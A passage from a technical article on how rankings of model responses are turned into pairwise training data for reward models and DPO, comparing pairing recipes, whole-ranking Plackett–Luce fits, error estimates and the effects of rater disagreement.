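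Best against worst can even reverse the order of two responses that raters never ranked together. Suppose A appears only in the slate with C and D, while C also appears in a second slate with two new responses, E of weight 3 and F of weight 1. In the best-against-worst pairs, E beats C by 6 to 1 and A beats C by only 4.6 to 1. The reward model can fit both slates exactly and keep the correct order within each, but it then scores E above A, although A has the greater weight. The fitted scores imply that E beats A 57% of the time, when in fact A beats E 57% of the time.

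The size of the slate also affects the scores. In Zhao and Xia's counterexample, the heavy item has twice the weight of each rival but looks three times as good in a slate of three and nine times as good in a slate of nine. With four or more responses of varying quality, usually no set of scores fits the odds exactly, even for one fixed slate.

### Recipes in use

For InstructGPT, OpenAI used all the pairs from each slate and divided the slate's loss by the number of pairs, so that a slate of nine responses didn't count six times as much as a slate of four. This averaging doesn't bias the scores.

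Shuffling the pairs into one dataset doesn't change the expected loss, so the overfitting it caused came from limited data, not from a bias in the pairs. Each response in a slate of nine could be used in eight separate updates. With one ranking per slate, a network that memorizes the responses can push the loss towards zero by widening every gap between their scores without limit. Treating each slate as a unit also saved computation, because the network had to process each response only once.

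A small experiment suggests that DPO has the same weakness. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a model to write sonnets and found no improvement over the starting model with 325 pairs from 65 prompts, but a slight improvement with 65 pairs from a separate set of prompts. The differences were a fraction of a point on a measure of text overlap, so they are only weak evidence that extra pairs from the same prompts add little.

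Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, trained an open chat model of the same name on one pair per prompt. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, which GPT-4 had rated on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The winner was the response with the highest average rating, and the loser was picked at random from the other three. They didn't always use the worst response as the loser because they wanted more varied pairs and a harder training task. They don't mention consistency, but under Plackett–Luce, picking the loser at random keeps the odds right because it divides the wins and losses from position-1 breaking by three on average.

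Breaking choices into pairs also wastes less information than one might expect. Vojnović and Yun studied data in which people choose one item from a set, and compared two ways of breaking each choice into pairs: pairing the chosen item with all the others, or with one at random. For Plackett–Luce choices, both give an upper bound on the squared error that matches the bound for maximum likelihood up to a constant factor. This comparison covers only methods that use the winner, so a developer who has the whole ranking and uses one of them still loses any information that the order of the losers could have added.

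*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) pairs the best of several reasoning strategies with each of the others, to give a clear signal about which strategy suits the problem. This is position-1 breaking, so it is also consistent under Plackett–Luce.

Pairing the best response with the worst is the most common method when a reward model, not a person, scores the responses. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) and *DCRM* (2025) both call this conventional practice for DPO, though *DCRM* proposes a different rule for choosing one pair from a pool. Examples of developers pairing neighbours in the ranking are harder to find, but Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried it along with two other methods in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*.

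### Filtering by margin or agreement

Many developers drop pairs whose responses got similar ratings, because those labels are the least reliable. But the same ratings also decide which response wins, so the filter depends on the outcome.

Suppose a judge's rating is the perceived value in a random utility model, and the developer keeps a pair only if the ratings differ by more than t. If the true gap is x and the noise is Gumbel, the odds among the kept pairs are

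[1 + exp(t + x)] / [1 + exp(t − x)].

With no filter, t is 0 and the odds are exp(x), which is correct. If a response has twice the weight of its rival, the odds rise from 2 to 2.7 when t is 1 and 3.4 when t is 2, and they approach 4 as t grows. A strict filter therefore almost doubles the score gap. With Gaussian noise, the odds grow without limit.

The filter has this effect because the weaker response's wins tend to be narrower, so dropping narrow results removes a larger share of them than of the stronger response's wins. Keeping only small margins has the opposite effect. If the ratings must differ by less than 1, the odds fall from 2 to about 1.4. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* prioritizes small margins in its second stage to teach the model fine distinctions, so the scores from that stage probably understate the true gaps.

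Dropping ties is a mild version of a margin filter. Coarse ratings like UltraFeedback's produce many ties, and a developer who excludes responses that tie with the best one is no longer using exactly position-1 breaking.

Filtering by agreement is less harmful if the raters share the same true scores. Suppose two raters judge the slate independently and the developer keeps only the pairs on which they agree. If each rater favours A over B with odds of 2 to 1, the kept pairs favour A by 4 to 1. Squaring the odds doubles every score gap under the Bradley–Terry model, so the developer can correct the scores by halving them. A majority vote of three raters also stretches the gaps, although it drops no pairs. It turns odds of 2 into 2.9 and odds of 4 into 8.6, which multiplies the gaps by 1.51 and 1.55 respectively. Treating each rater's vote as a separate comparison avoids this stretching.

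The developer can also choose the pairs before anyone labels them. Han and colleagues suggest generating a large pool of responses, which is cheap, and sending raters only the pairs that should improve the final language model most. In their tests, including DPO on film reviews and on Anthropic's dialogue data, this method needed fewer labels than common ways of choosing pairs. Choosing pairs this way causes no bias of the kind described here, because the choice can't depend on the rater's answer. A margin filter based on an older reward model's scores also avoids this bias, if the labels come from a fresh judgment.

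### The recipes compared

The table applies the theorems and calculations above to each recipe. Most papers that use these recipes don't discuss consistency. The last column gives the odds under Gumbel noise for a slate of five responses, where one has weight 2 and the others have weight 1. The correct odds of the strong response against any other are 2.

| Recipe | Example | Right scores with Gumbel noise? | Right scores with symmetric noise? | Odds (should be 2) |
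|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | InstructGPT | Yes | Yes, if the formula matches the noise | 2 |
| Best against every other | *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, first stage | Yes | No | 2 |
| Best against one random other | Tunstall and colleagues | Yes | No | 2 |
| Best against worst | Common in DPO | No | No | 5 |
| Best against every other, plus every other against worst | Ding and colleagues | No | No | 2.2 |
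| Neighbours | Ding and colleagues | No | No | 1.4 |
| Ratings must differ by more than 1 | Common in DPO, with various margins | No | No | 2.7 |
| Two raters must agree | | Yes, after halving | No | 4 |

In this table, pairing the best response with the worst more than doubles the score gap, and pairing neighbours in the ranking halves it. A "no" can also mean a small error, as in the earlier Gaussian example.

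### An experiment with neighbours

Ding and colleagues built RoleRM, a reward model for role-playing dialogue. Trained annotators ranked five responses to each turn of a conversation, and the researchers turned the rankings into pairs in three ways, keeping the other training settings the same. The first kept only the 4 pairs of neighbours. The second, which they call "Best/Worst", kept 7 pairs: the best response against every other, and every other against the worst. The third kept all 10 (full breaking). Best/Worst is therefore closer to full breaking than to the single best-against-worst pair that DPO developers use.

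Training on pairs of neighbours in the ranking did not converge reliably. The other two methods did better. With all the pairs, the model improved for two passes through the data and got slightly worse in the third, while with the best and worst pairs it improved early and then fluctuated.

Ding and colleagues argue that neighbours are close in quality, so the loss gives weak and inconsistent updates that don't add up to a coherent order over distant responses. The theorems suggest another explanation, which is that neighbour pairs have the wrong odds, and that the odds change with the other responses in the ranking.

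The size of the Bradley–Terry loss's gradient on a pair depends on the gap between the *network's* scores, not the true gap. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about DPO, where every pair starts with the same gradient weight however far apart its ratings are. Likewise, if a reward model starts by giving all responses about the same score, its initial gradients are about as large for close pairs as for distant ones. The average gradient over close pairs can still be weak, because their labels contradict one another more often.

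The two explanations therefore overlap. In the slate of five from the table, the strong response wins 67% of all its comparisons but only 58% of those with its neighbours in the ranking. Using only neighbouring pairs therefore halves the average push at the start of training, which is proportional to the excess over 50%. This drop comes entirely from selecting pairs by their positions in the ranking, not from close true scores, since all four rivals have the same weight.

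The experiment can't separate the explanations. It also varied the amount of data, because the three recipes kept 4, 7 and 10 pairs per ranking. Training on four random pairs from each ranking would have controlled for this. To isolate closeness, the researchers could have used an older reward model to choose four pairs with close scores, then labelled them with the annotators' preferences. Such pairs are close in quality but still have the right odds. If training on them worked as badly as training on neighbours, weak gradients would be the better explanation.

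The statistical explanation is also incomplete. The benchmark tests only which of two responses gets the higher score, and neighbour pairs still slightly favour the better response. With enough data, a reward model trained on them should order most responses correctly, so noise, as well as bias, probably causes much of the failure.

Ding and colleagues then removed uncertain labels by majority vote and a second check, which made both of the better recipes more stable. Having several experts re-check the best and worst responses in the uncertain slates helped further. The final model, trained from scratch on a larger mix of data, chose the better response 88% of the time, compared with 71% for the best existing open model they tested. That gain comes from cleaner and broader data as well as the choice of pairs. Majority votes also stretch the scores, but this doesn't affect the test result,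 which depends only on which response scores higher.

### Why high contrast often wins

Developers may keep pairing the best response with the worst, despite the distorted scores, because in most experiments on DPO, larger differences between the two responses give better results, up to a point.

The clearest evidence for using high-contrast pairs comes from image generation. In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated four images per prompt and scored them with a reward model. Training on the pair with the largest score difference was faster and gave better final results than training on all six pairs, while training on the pair with the smallest difference gave the worst results. In their example, the four images score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. Three of the six pairs compare the good image with a bad one,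 but the differences within the other three may be little more than noise, and DPO treats all six preferences as equally certain.

Xiao and colleagues found a limit to this advantage in language models. They sampled between 5 and 200 responses per prompt and trained on the best and the worst. Larger samples brought no steady improvement, and for one model they made the results clearly worse. They then picked seven points in each prompt's distribution of reward scores, from the lowest to the highest, and trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. Pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it usually worked best. With this pairing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 48.2% of comparisons, after a correction for length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another language model judges the answers. This was about 3 points better than the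 conventional recipe. Pairing responses one and two standard deviations above the mean gave only 34.6%.

For everyday use, they recommend pairing the best of a large sample with the worst of five random responses, which roughly approximates the point two standard deviations below the mean. The lowest of five draws from a normal distribution averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but what matters may be that this method avoids the extremely bad responses found in large samples.

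*AIR* (2025) also supports moderate contrast. Pairs whose ratings differed by 2 or 3 points beat pairs with smaller margins by 1.3 points on average and pairs with larger margins by 5.4. The paper attributes this to small margins adding noise and large ones making the task too easy, so that the model overfits.

Tsai and colleagues found that the minimum margin for keeping a preference pair hardly mattered. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs that GPT-4o had rated from 0 to 6, with minimum margins from 1 to 5. Raising the minimum cut the number of pairs from about 149,000 to 1,800, but the length-corrected win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. Each setting had a single run, and none used unfiltered pairs, so the experiment can't show whether filtering helps. It does suggest that a small set of clear pairs can work as well as a set 80 times larger.

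These results are consistent with the theorems because a win rate depends on how good the trained model's responses are, not on whether its implicit reward has the right gaps. Three mechanisms could make high-contrast pairs useful even though they distort the reward.

Best-against-worst pairs have cleaner labels. In the running example, the better response wins 80% of these comparisons, compared with 71% of all comparisons and 67% of those between neighbours in the ranking. With limited data and a noisy judge, a biased but cleaner signal can easily be more useful than an unbiased one.

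High contrast also widens the gaps between scores, which has much the same effect as a weaker KL penalty. The model then moves further towards the responses that the judge prefers, and may score higher on a benchmark with a similar judge. To tell whether the pairs themselves are better, a researcher would need to retune β for each recipe and compare models that have moved equally far from the reference model.

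The last problem is specific to automatic scoring. A fixed reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so it always ranks a given pair the same way. The Bradley–Terry loss then has no finite optimum, and more training keeps widening the gaps between the learned scores. No method of making pairs can recover the "true" gaps, because there are none. What the language model learns depends on when training stops and how the model generalizes. The theorems are a much better guide to noisy human rankings than to these pipelines.

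Some filters that look sensible work poorly, though. Tsai and colleagues mixed responses from GPT-4o, the "teacher", with those of the model they were training. When they kept only the pairs that the teacher's response won, the length-corrected win rate fell from 43.9% to 38.0%. This filter removes every comparison that the teacher lost, so nothing in the remaining data limits how much better the teacher can look. Declaring the teacher the winner without checking the ratings gave an even lower win rate, 35.2%. These were again single runs, and the same judge supplied the ratings and the test results, but a drop is what one would expect from deleting one side's wins.

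Developers can also use the size of a difference without discarding pairs. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes soft labels, which record a slight preference as, say, 0.6 instead of 1. Chen and colleagues dropped pairs altogether and weighted each image by its score minus the average for the prompt, divided by the standard deviation, so that near-ties had almost no influence on each other. Training on all the images this way worked better than training on the highest-contrast pairs. This suggests that much of the benefit of filtering came from treating close results as uncertain, and that the developer didn't need to discard them.

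## Is it better to fit the whole ranking than all its pairs?

If the Plackett–Luce model holds, fitting the whole ranking is slightly more precise than fitting all its pairs, though both methods converge to the same scores. For equally good responses, fitting the pairs takes about 4% more rankings to reach the same precision with slates of three, and about 14% more with slates of nine. The difference is small enough that experiments have struggled to detect it, and it can reverse if raters order the bottom of each ranking carelessly.

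The whole-ranking loss for a slate of m responses is the negative logarithm of its Plackett–Luce probability. This is the sum, over positions k from 1 to m − 1, of

ln[exp(r(k)) + … + exp(r(m))] − r(k),

where r(k) is the network's score for the response in position k. A program that keeps a running total from the bottom up needs about m steps, while the Bradley–Terry loss needs one step for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs. For a reward model, both are trivial next to the cost of running the network, which either method needs to do only once per response. Speed, the original reason for breaking rankings into pairs, therefore hardly matters here, though it still does for Gaussian noise.

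### Why pairs from one ranking are dependent

Suppose A, B and C are equally good. A then ranks first, beating both B and C, a third of the time. If the two comparisons were independent, A would beat both only a quarter of the time, because it beats each one half the time. They aren't independent because the rater perceives A only once per ranking, so noise that favors A helps it in both comparisons.

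Many comparisons also follow from others. The 36 pairwise comparisons among nine responses could come out in about 69 billion ways if they were independent, but nine responses can be ranked in only 362,880 ways.

Pairs that share no response are independent, so Hajek and colleagues also study a method that randomly splits each slate into pairs, with each response in at most one pair. This removes the dependence but discards most of the pairs. With nine equally good responses, it keeps 4 of the 36 pairs, and the variance of the scores is 2.7 times as large as with all the pairs.

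### The sandwich formula

Ignoring the dependence doesn't bias the all-pairs fit, but it does make the usual error estimates too small. The correct ones come from what statisticians call the sandwich formula. Zhao and Xia prove that when a likelihood fit to pairs is consistent, its errors are approximately normal for a large number n of rankings, with covariance

K⁻¹ G K⁻¹ / n.

K is the expected curvature of the loss from one ranking, and G is the covariance of that loss's gradient, both at the true scores. One score is fixed at 0 because K otherwise has no inverse. If the pairs were independent, G would equal K and the formula would reduce to K⁻¹/n, which is what standard software reports.

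To estimate G, an analyst has to add up the gradients of all the pairs in each ranking before computing the covariance. Treating each pair's gradient separately leaves out the dependence between pairs from the same ranking. For the same reason, an analyst who estimates errors by resampling should resample whole rankings, not pairs.

Recent theory for the Bradley–Terry model has the same limitation. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error in the gap between any two scores by treating the comparisons as wires in an electrical network. The error is small when many short paths connect the two items. But the proof assumes that the comparisons are independent. One person's ranking of nine responses, split into pairs, forms the same network as 36 people each comparing a different pair, but the single ranking gives much less precise scores.

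### Equally good responses

The size of the loss is easiest to calculate when all m responses are equally good. Only differences between scores matter, so the scores can vary in m − 1 independent directions. By symmetry these directions are all alike, so K and G each reduce to a single number.

For the all-pairs fit, the gradient for a response depends on how many others it beats. This is equally likely to be any number from 0 to m − 1, so its variance is (m² − 1)/12. Adding this up over the m responses and dividing by the m − 1 directions gives G = m(m + 1)/12. Each comparison has a curvature of 1/4, so a response's m − 1 comparisons contribute (m − 1)/4, and the same steps give K = m/4. The variance per ranking is then

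G/K² = 4(m + 1)/(3m).

If the pairs were independent, a response's number of wins would be distributed like the number of heads in m − 1 coin tosses, with variance (m − 1)/4. The true variance is (m + 1)/3 times as large. With nine responses, the variance is 6.67 instead of 2.

For the whole-ranking fit, the variance is the inverse of the Fisher information, which measures how much the data reveal about the scores. A pick from s responses gives (1/s)(1 − 1/s) of information about each, or (s − 1)/s in total. Adding this up over all the picks, with s running from m down to 2, gives m − H_m, where H_m = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. Spreading this over m − 1 directions gives a variance per ranking of

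(m − 1)/(m − H_m).

The information matrix that Hajek and colleagues derive for equal scores gives the same variance. This is the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance that any unbiased method can achieve.

| Responses | Variance, whole ranking | Variance, all pairs | Efficiency of all pairs | True variance of all-pairs fit ÷ variance if pairs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% | 1 |
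| 3 | 1.71 | 1.78 | 96% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.57 | 1.67 | 94% | 1.67 |
| 9 | 1.30 | 1.48 | 88% | 3.33 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 1.35 | 78% | 33.7 |
| Limit | 1 | 1.33 | 75% | no limit |

The variance of the estimated gap between two scores is twice the variance in the table, divided by the number of rankings. With 100 rankings of nine responses, the gap's standard error is 0.16 for the whole-ranking fit and 0.17 for the all-pairs fit. Underestimating the error is a bigger problem than this loss of precision. An analyst who treats the pairs as independent would report a standard error of 0.09 for the all-pairs fit, and the resulting "95%" confidence intervals would contain the true gap only about 72% of the time.

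The efficiencies in the table also hold when raters rank slates of equal size from a large pool instead of the same slate repeatedly, and when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, provided the responses are equally good. This is because both variances change by the same factor in each case.

When responses differ in quality, the efficiency depends on the gap being estimated. In the running example with weights 4, 2 and 1, the all-pairs fit is 99% efficient for the gap between A and B, 96% for A and C, and 93% for B and C.

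### How the pairs are weighted

When the responses are equally good, fitting all the pairs loses precision only because it gives every pair the same weight. With nine responses, the first pick produces eight pairs and the last produces one, so the first has eight times as much influence, although it contains less than twice as much information (8/9 compared with 1/2).

An analyst can correct this by dividing each pair's weight by the number of responses still available at that pick. If the responses are equally good, the gradient is then exactly proportional to that of the whole-ranking loss, so the fit loses no efficiency. All the pairs from one pick still have the same weight, which keeps the fit consistent under Plackett–Luce. Khetan and Oh divide by one less than the number of available responses, which gives an efficiency of 97% with nine responses.

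If the responses differ in quality, the best multipliers depend on the unknown scores. Computing these multipliers involves an average over all m! rankings, and Zhao and Xia know of no efficient way to do it. Instead, they start with Khetan and Oh's method, then refit with extra weight on pairs of items whose estimated scores are close.

Their test used the same range of simulated scores as their Gaussian one, but with Plackett–Luce rankings, and with the Cramér–Rao bound as the benchmark. With many rankings, two rounds of Maystre and Grossglauser's whole-ranking algorithm gave the smallest error, followed by the refitted pairs and then Khetan and Oh's method. The order was reversed for speed. The test didn't include the ordinary all-pairs fit, so it doesn't show how much precision equal weights lose when scores are far apart.

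Suppose half of the slates have four responses and half have nine, all drawn at random from a pool of equally good responses. A ranking of nine contains about 3.2 times as much information as a ranking of four, but averaging the loss over the pairs in each slate, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, gives both rankings the same total weight. The next table compares the whole-ranking fit with four ways of weighting the pairs.

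| Weight of each pair in a slate of m | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| 1 (every pair counts equally) | 84% |
| 1/(m − 1) (Hajek and colleagues) | 87% |
| 1/(m + 1) (the best choice here) | 89% |
| 2/[m(m − 1)] (average over the slate) | 67% |

In this example, averaging loses more precision than breaking the rankings into pairs. A developer can still process each slate as a unit to reduce overfitting, but divide its loss by m + 1 instead of by the number of pairs. The calculation covers only statistical precision, so it doesn't rule out other reasons for averaging, such as more stable training.

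### Error bounds for reward models

Zhu and colleagues also compare the two ways of fitting a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Their error bound for the whole-ranking fit has a factor of m², or 81 for slates of nine, that the bound for pairs doesn't have. It also gets worse more quickly than the bound for pairs as the range of possible rewards grows. They attribute the extra factor to a loose proof, so that factor doesn't imply a larger error.

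Their theorem on variance supports the opposite conclusion. As the number of rankings grows, the errors of both methods approach a normal distribution. Its covariance is the inverse of the Fisher information for the whole-ranking fit and is given by the sandwich formula for the all-pairs fit. The whole-ranking fit is maximum likelihood, so in large samples it is at least as precise. This conclusion doesn't depend on an error in the printed formula for the whole-ranking fit's information, which counts every pair of responses twice and so halves the variance. For slates of two, where the methods are identical, the printed formulas would make the whole-ranking fit look twice as precise.

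Zhu and colleagues then simulated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses, with random features and a random reward in three dimensions. Both methods converged as the number of rankings grew. Fitting the whole ranking gave a smaller error than fitting all its pairs, and the difference was larger with nine responses than with four, which agrees with the calculation above.

For random slates from a large pool, Hajek and colleagues prove a near-optimal bound for fitting all pairs, and similar bounds hold for fitting the whole ranking and for fitting separate pairs. They compare these bounds with a limit that applies even to a method that can use the raters' perceived values, not just their order. These results can't help an analyst choose between the three methods, because they don't account for constant factors. When the scores are close together, the constant in the bound on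 the root-mean-square error is about 45 for the whole ranking and 16 for all pairs, even though the whole-ranking fit is more precise.

Their simulation shows how much the constants can matter. They generated between 16 and 128 complete rankings of 1,024 items, cut each one into random slates of equal size, and fitted the slates by maximum likelihood. With many rankings, reducing the slate size from all the items to two multiplied the squared error by about 4 when the items were equally good, and by about 6 when their scores ranged from −2 to 2. Slates of two are separate pairs, so keeping only separate pairs can require several times as much data, even though the method's bound is nearly optimal.

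Han and Xu prove that the errors of both fits are approximately normal even when slates vary in size and some items appear much more often than others, as long as the comparisons are balanced enough. When slates hold more than two items, a pair of items can share a large fraction of their slates however big the pool is. The two estimated scores are then correlated, and an analyst has to allow for this when calculating the error in their difference. With ordinary pairwise comparisons, the shared fraction usually goes to zero as the network grows.

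### When the lower ranks are noisy

All of these results assume that raters rank the last places as carefully as the first. But sorting nine responses is tedious, and a rater who has found the best few may order the rest almost at random.

The whole-ranking fit is more sensitive to this because it gives more weight to the late picks, which is also why it is more precise when the model holds. With nine responses of nearly equal quality, the order of the bottom four provides 31% of the information in the whole-ranking fit, but only 6 of the 36 pairs (17%). If raters order those four at random, the fitted gaps between scores shrink by 31% with the whole-ranking fit and by 17% with all pairs.

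Shrinking every gap equally would be easy to correct, but the estimates also get noisier relative to the shrunken gaps. The next table gives the efficiency of the all-pairs fit after allowing for this. A value above 100% means the all-pairs fit is better.

| Places at the bottom in random order | Slate of four | Slate of nine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 88% |
| Last two | 119% | 98% |
| Last three | 153% | 112% |
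| Last four | | 128% |

When raters rank four responses and order just the last two carelessly, fitting all the pairs works better than fitting the whole ranking. This is an extreme case, since most raters probably get less careful gradually, but it shows that the whole-ranking fit can easily lose its advantage.

A developer who knows where raters start ordering carelessly can do better than either method by fitting only the picks before that point. Each pick is a separate term in the Plackett–Luce loss, so the developer can drop the last few terms or ask raters only for their top five in order. If the bottom four of nine items are in random order, the whole-ranking fit has 69% of the precision of this shortened fit, and the all-pairs fit has 88%. The shortened fit is consistent under Plackett–Luce but not under Gaussian noise.

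### Robots trained on rankings of images

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* compares the two losses in training a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. In each round of training, the vision-language model GPT-5.6 Luna ranked four random groups of three, four or five images by how close the task was to completion. One version of the reward model used the whole-ranking loss and the other used all the pairs, and the robot then trained on the learned reward. Each setting had five runs, and each run ended with 20 test attempts.

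The table gives the average success rates, with the whole-ranking loss first and all pairs second.

| Images per ranking | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% / 83% | 40% / 44% | 22% / 36% |
| 4 | 86% / 84% | 48% / 52% | 41% / 45% |
| 5 | 81% / 89% | 54% / 47% | 26% / 7% |

Fitting all the pairs did better than fitting the whole ranking in six of the nine settings, and averaged 54% compared with 52%. The only difference that looked significant was the whole ranking's advantage on the button task with five images (p = 0.045), but the p-value rose to 0.405 after correcting for the nine comparisons.

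Keeping the full ranking may help when rankings are longer, which is how the paper interprets the button result, but the experiment is too small to show it. If the images were equally good, the all-pairs fit would have an efficiency of 92% with five images. The experiment could not detect such a small loss, because its averages have standard errors of up to 22 percentage points. The result counts slightly against the idea that pairs cope better with noisy lower ranks, because longer rankings should be the hardest for the model to order.

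Ordinary pairwise comparisons also performed well. When the model compared four separate pairs of images per round, the robot succeeded in 89% of attempts at the drawer task, 39% at the door and 38% at the button. A version that had the model analyse each pair before choosing reached 92%, 39% and 28%. Both methods used fewer images per round than the rankings did, so the rankings' extra information had no clear effect on the final result.

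With one ranking of three images per round instead of four, average success on the drawer task fell to 49% with the whole-ranking loss and 55% with pairs. Individual runs ranged from 0% to 85% with the whole-ranking loss and from 0% to 100% with pairs. Success therefore varied much more between runs of the same method than between the two methods.

These results and the similar finding by Lee, Yi and Oh don't contradict the theory. The theory is about errors in the scores when the model holds and data are plentiful, while a robot's success also depends on exploration and on how well the network generalizes.

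### Language models trained on rankings

The clearest result in favour of whole rankings is in Haldar, Xing and Song's *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026). They took prompts from UltraFeedback, had five language models answer each one, and ranked the answers with a reward model. They then trained several language models with ordinary DPO on pairs and with a version that uses the Plackett–Luce loss on the whole ranking.

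To measure the result, they ranked the answers by the trained model's average log-probability per token and computed the Spearman correlation with the original ranking, which is 1 for a perfect match. The whole-ranking version did better on all three models in this test, with correlations of 0.113 versus 0.100 on the first, 0.047 versus 0.042 on the second and 0.453 versus 0.448 on the third. With five training runs per setting, the differences on the first and third models are several times the standard errors.

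Two features of the experiment favoured whole rankings. Haldar and colleagues kept only rankings in which neighbouring answers had clearly different reward scores, which removed the noisy orderings that hurt the whole-ranking loss most. They also trained both methods for the same number of steps. A ranking of five answers becomes ten pairs, so if the batches held equal numbers of examples, the pairwise run would have covered only a tenth as many rankings. A fairer test would process all the pairs from a ranking together, as the robot experiment did.

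The choice of loss function made a bigger difference than the choice between pairs and rankings. Haldar and colleagues' method uses whole rankings but replaces the Plackett–Luce loss. It raises the implicit rewards of high-ranked answers and lowers those of low-ranked ones, with more weight on answers that are far apart in the ranking. On the first model, the best version of the method reached a correlation of 0.165. Under certain conditions, the method is guaranteed in theory to get the order right, but not the gaps between scores.

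The Plackett–Luce version of DPO also improved the quality of generated text only modestly. On AlpacaEval 2, it won between 49% and 69% of comparisons with the same model before training, depending on the model. One version of the new method won between 55% and 95%. Haldar and colleagues don't report a win rate for ordinary DPO here, so these results can't show whether training on whole rankings produces better text than training on pairs.

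### Ranking the comparisons themselves

The Plackett–Luce loss can also use information that the pairs don't contain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) applies it to rankings of comparisons instead of responses. Because people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, the method sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. It adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom of every ranking, so that the model also learns to score the preferred response higher. When a ranking has only one real comparison, the loss is identical to the Bradley–Terry loss.

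In tests with simulated choices and response times, the method matched a Bradley–Terry fit with 61% to 83% as much data. Shuffling the response times removed the benefit, so it came from the times, not the form of the loss. The method saves much more data than a developer could save by switching from all pairs to whole rankings of a few responses, but it requires a usable measure of how strong each preference is.

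Kaufmann and colleagues also note that splitting the comparisons into shorter rankings sometimes makes the method more robust when response times are a noisy measure of preference strength. Shorter rankings contain less information about the order, but a misplaced comparison affects fewer others.

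## What happens when raters disagree or the model is wrong?

If raters want different things, no single set of scores is correct for all of them, and each fitting method converges to its own compromise. Fitting all the pairs and fitting whole rankings lead to the same scores when the Plackett–Luce model holds, but with two groups of raters they can rank different items first, and collecting more data doesn't fix this. Pooling the pairs also discards the record of which preferences came from the same rater, which an analyst needs to find the groups.

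### The closest wrong model

When no scores reproduce the data, a likelihood fit converges to the scores whose predictions are closest to the data in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all possible outcomes, where p is an outcome's actual probability and q is its predicted probability. It is zero when the predictions are right and positive otherwise.

The whole-ranking fit treats each possible ranking as an outcome. The all-pairs fit treats each comparison as a separate outcome, so it minimizes the total divergence between actual and predicted win rates, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. Under Plackett–Luce, the true scores are optimal for both fits, but when the model is wrong, the two fits usually give different scores. The logistic fit to Gaussian noise was a mild case, because it still put the items in the right order.

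Suppose 60% of raters rank three items ABC and 40% rank them BCA. A then beats both B and C in 60% of rankings, and B always beats C. The table gives the weights each method converges to, with A's weight set to 1.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, Bradley–Terry fit | 1 | 1.36 | 0.29 |
| All pairs, 2013 equations | 1 | 1.08 | 0.25 |
| Whole ranking | 1 | 1.63 | 0.45 |
| Position-1 breaking, Bradley–Terry fit | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

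The first three methods put A in the middle, although one group ranks it first and the other ranks it last. In the all-pairs and whole-ranking likelihood fits, the most probable ranking is BAC, which no rater gave. The all-pairs fit predicts that A beats B 42% of the time and the whole-ranking fit predicts 38%, but 60% of raters prefer A to B.

Position-1 breaking and full breaking are both consistent under Plackett–Luce, but here one ranks A first and the other ranks B first. The two likelihood fits can also disagree. If the groups make up 68% and 32% of raters, fitting all the pairs ranks A first, but fitting whole rankings still ranks B first.

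The result also depends on how often raters see each pair. Suppose each rater in the 60–40 example judges only one pair, and the analyst asks about A and B twice as often as about each of the other pairs. A and B then get equal scores. If the analyst asks about A and B even more often, A comes first, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce a set of win rates only if the odds multiply, so that the odds of A against C equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C. The example breaks this rule, because B's odds against C are infinite and A's are only 1.5. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats the win rates as the learning target and works out when a Bradley–Terry model can represent them. Most sets of win rates don't meet this condition because, as Fang and colleagues point out, n items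 have n(n − 1)/2 win rates but only n − 1 free score differences. Nine items, for example, have 36 win rates and 8 free score differences.

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank the items ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. The all-pairs fit gives the three items equal scores, so it predicts that either item in a pair is equally likely to win.

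### Borda count

B wins the all-pairs fit in the 60–40 example because it has the highest Borda count. The Borda count, an old voting rule, gives an item one point for every item ranked below it. Dividing an item's average count per ranking by the number of opponents gives its average win rate, which is 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C.

A balanced all-pairs fit, in which every pair of items is compared equally often, always sorts items this way. For complete rankings, this means sorting by average rank, which follows from Han and Xu's result and holds however much the raters disagree.

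Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for reward learning with hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's answer but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity and, if some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the instructions. The theorem assumes that the analyst chooses pairs uniformly at random and adds a small penalty on large scores to keep them finite.

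They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, but a few need the information badly. The average benefit of mentioning the grants is positive, but the Borda count favors leaving them out because it depends mostly on how many people prefer an answer and little on how strongly they prefer it. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie, since a rater who wants A to win can help it by ranking A's closest rival last.

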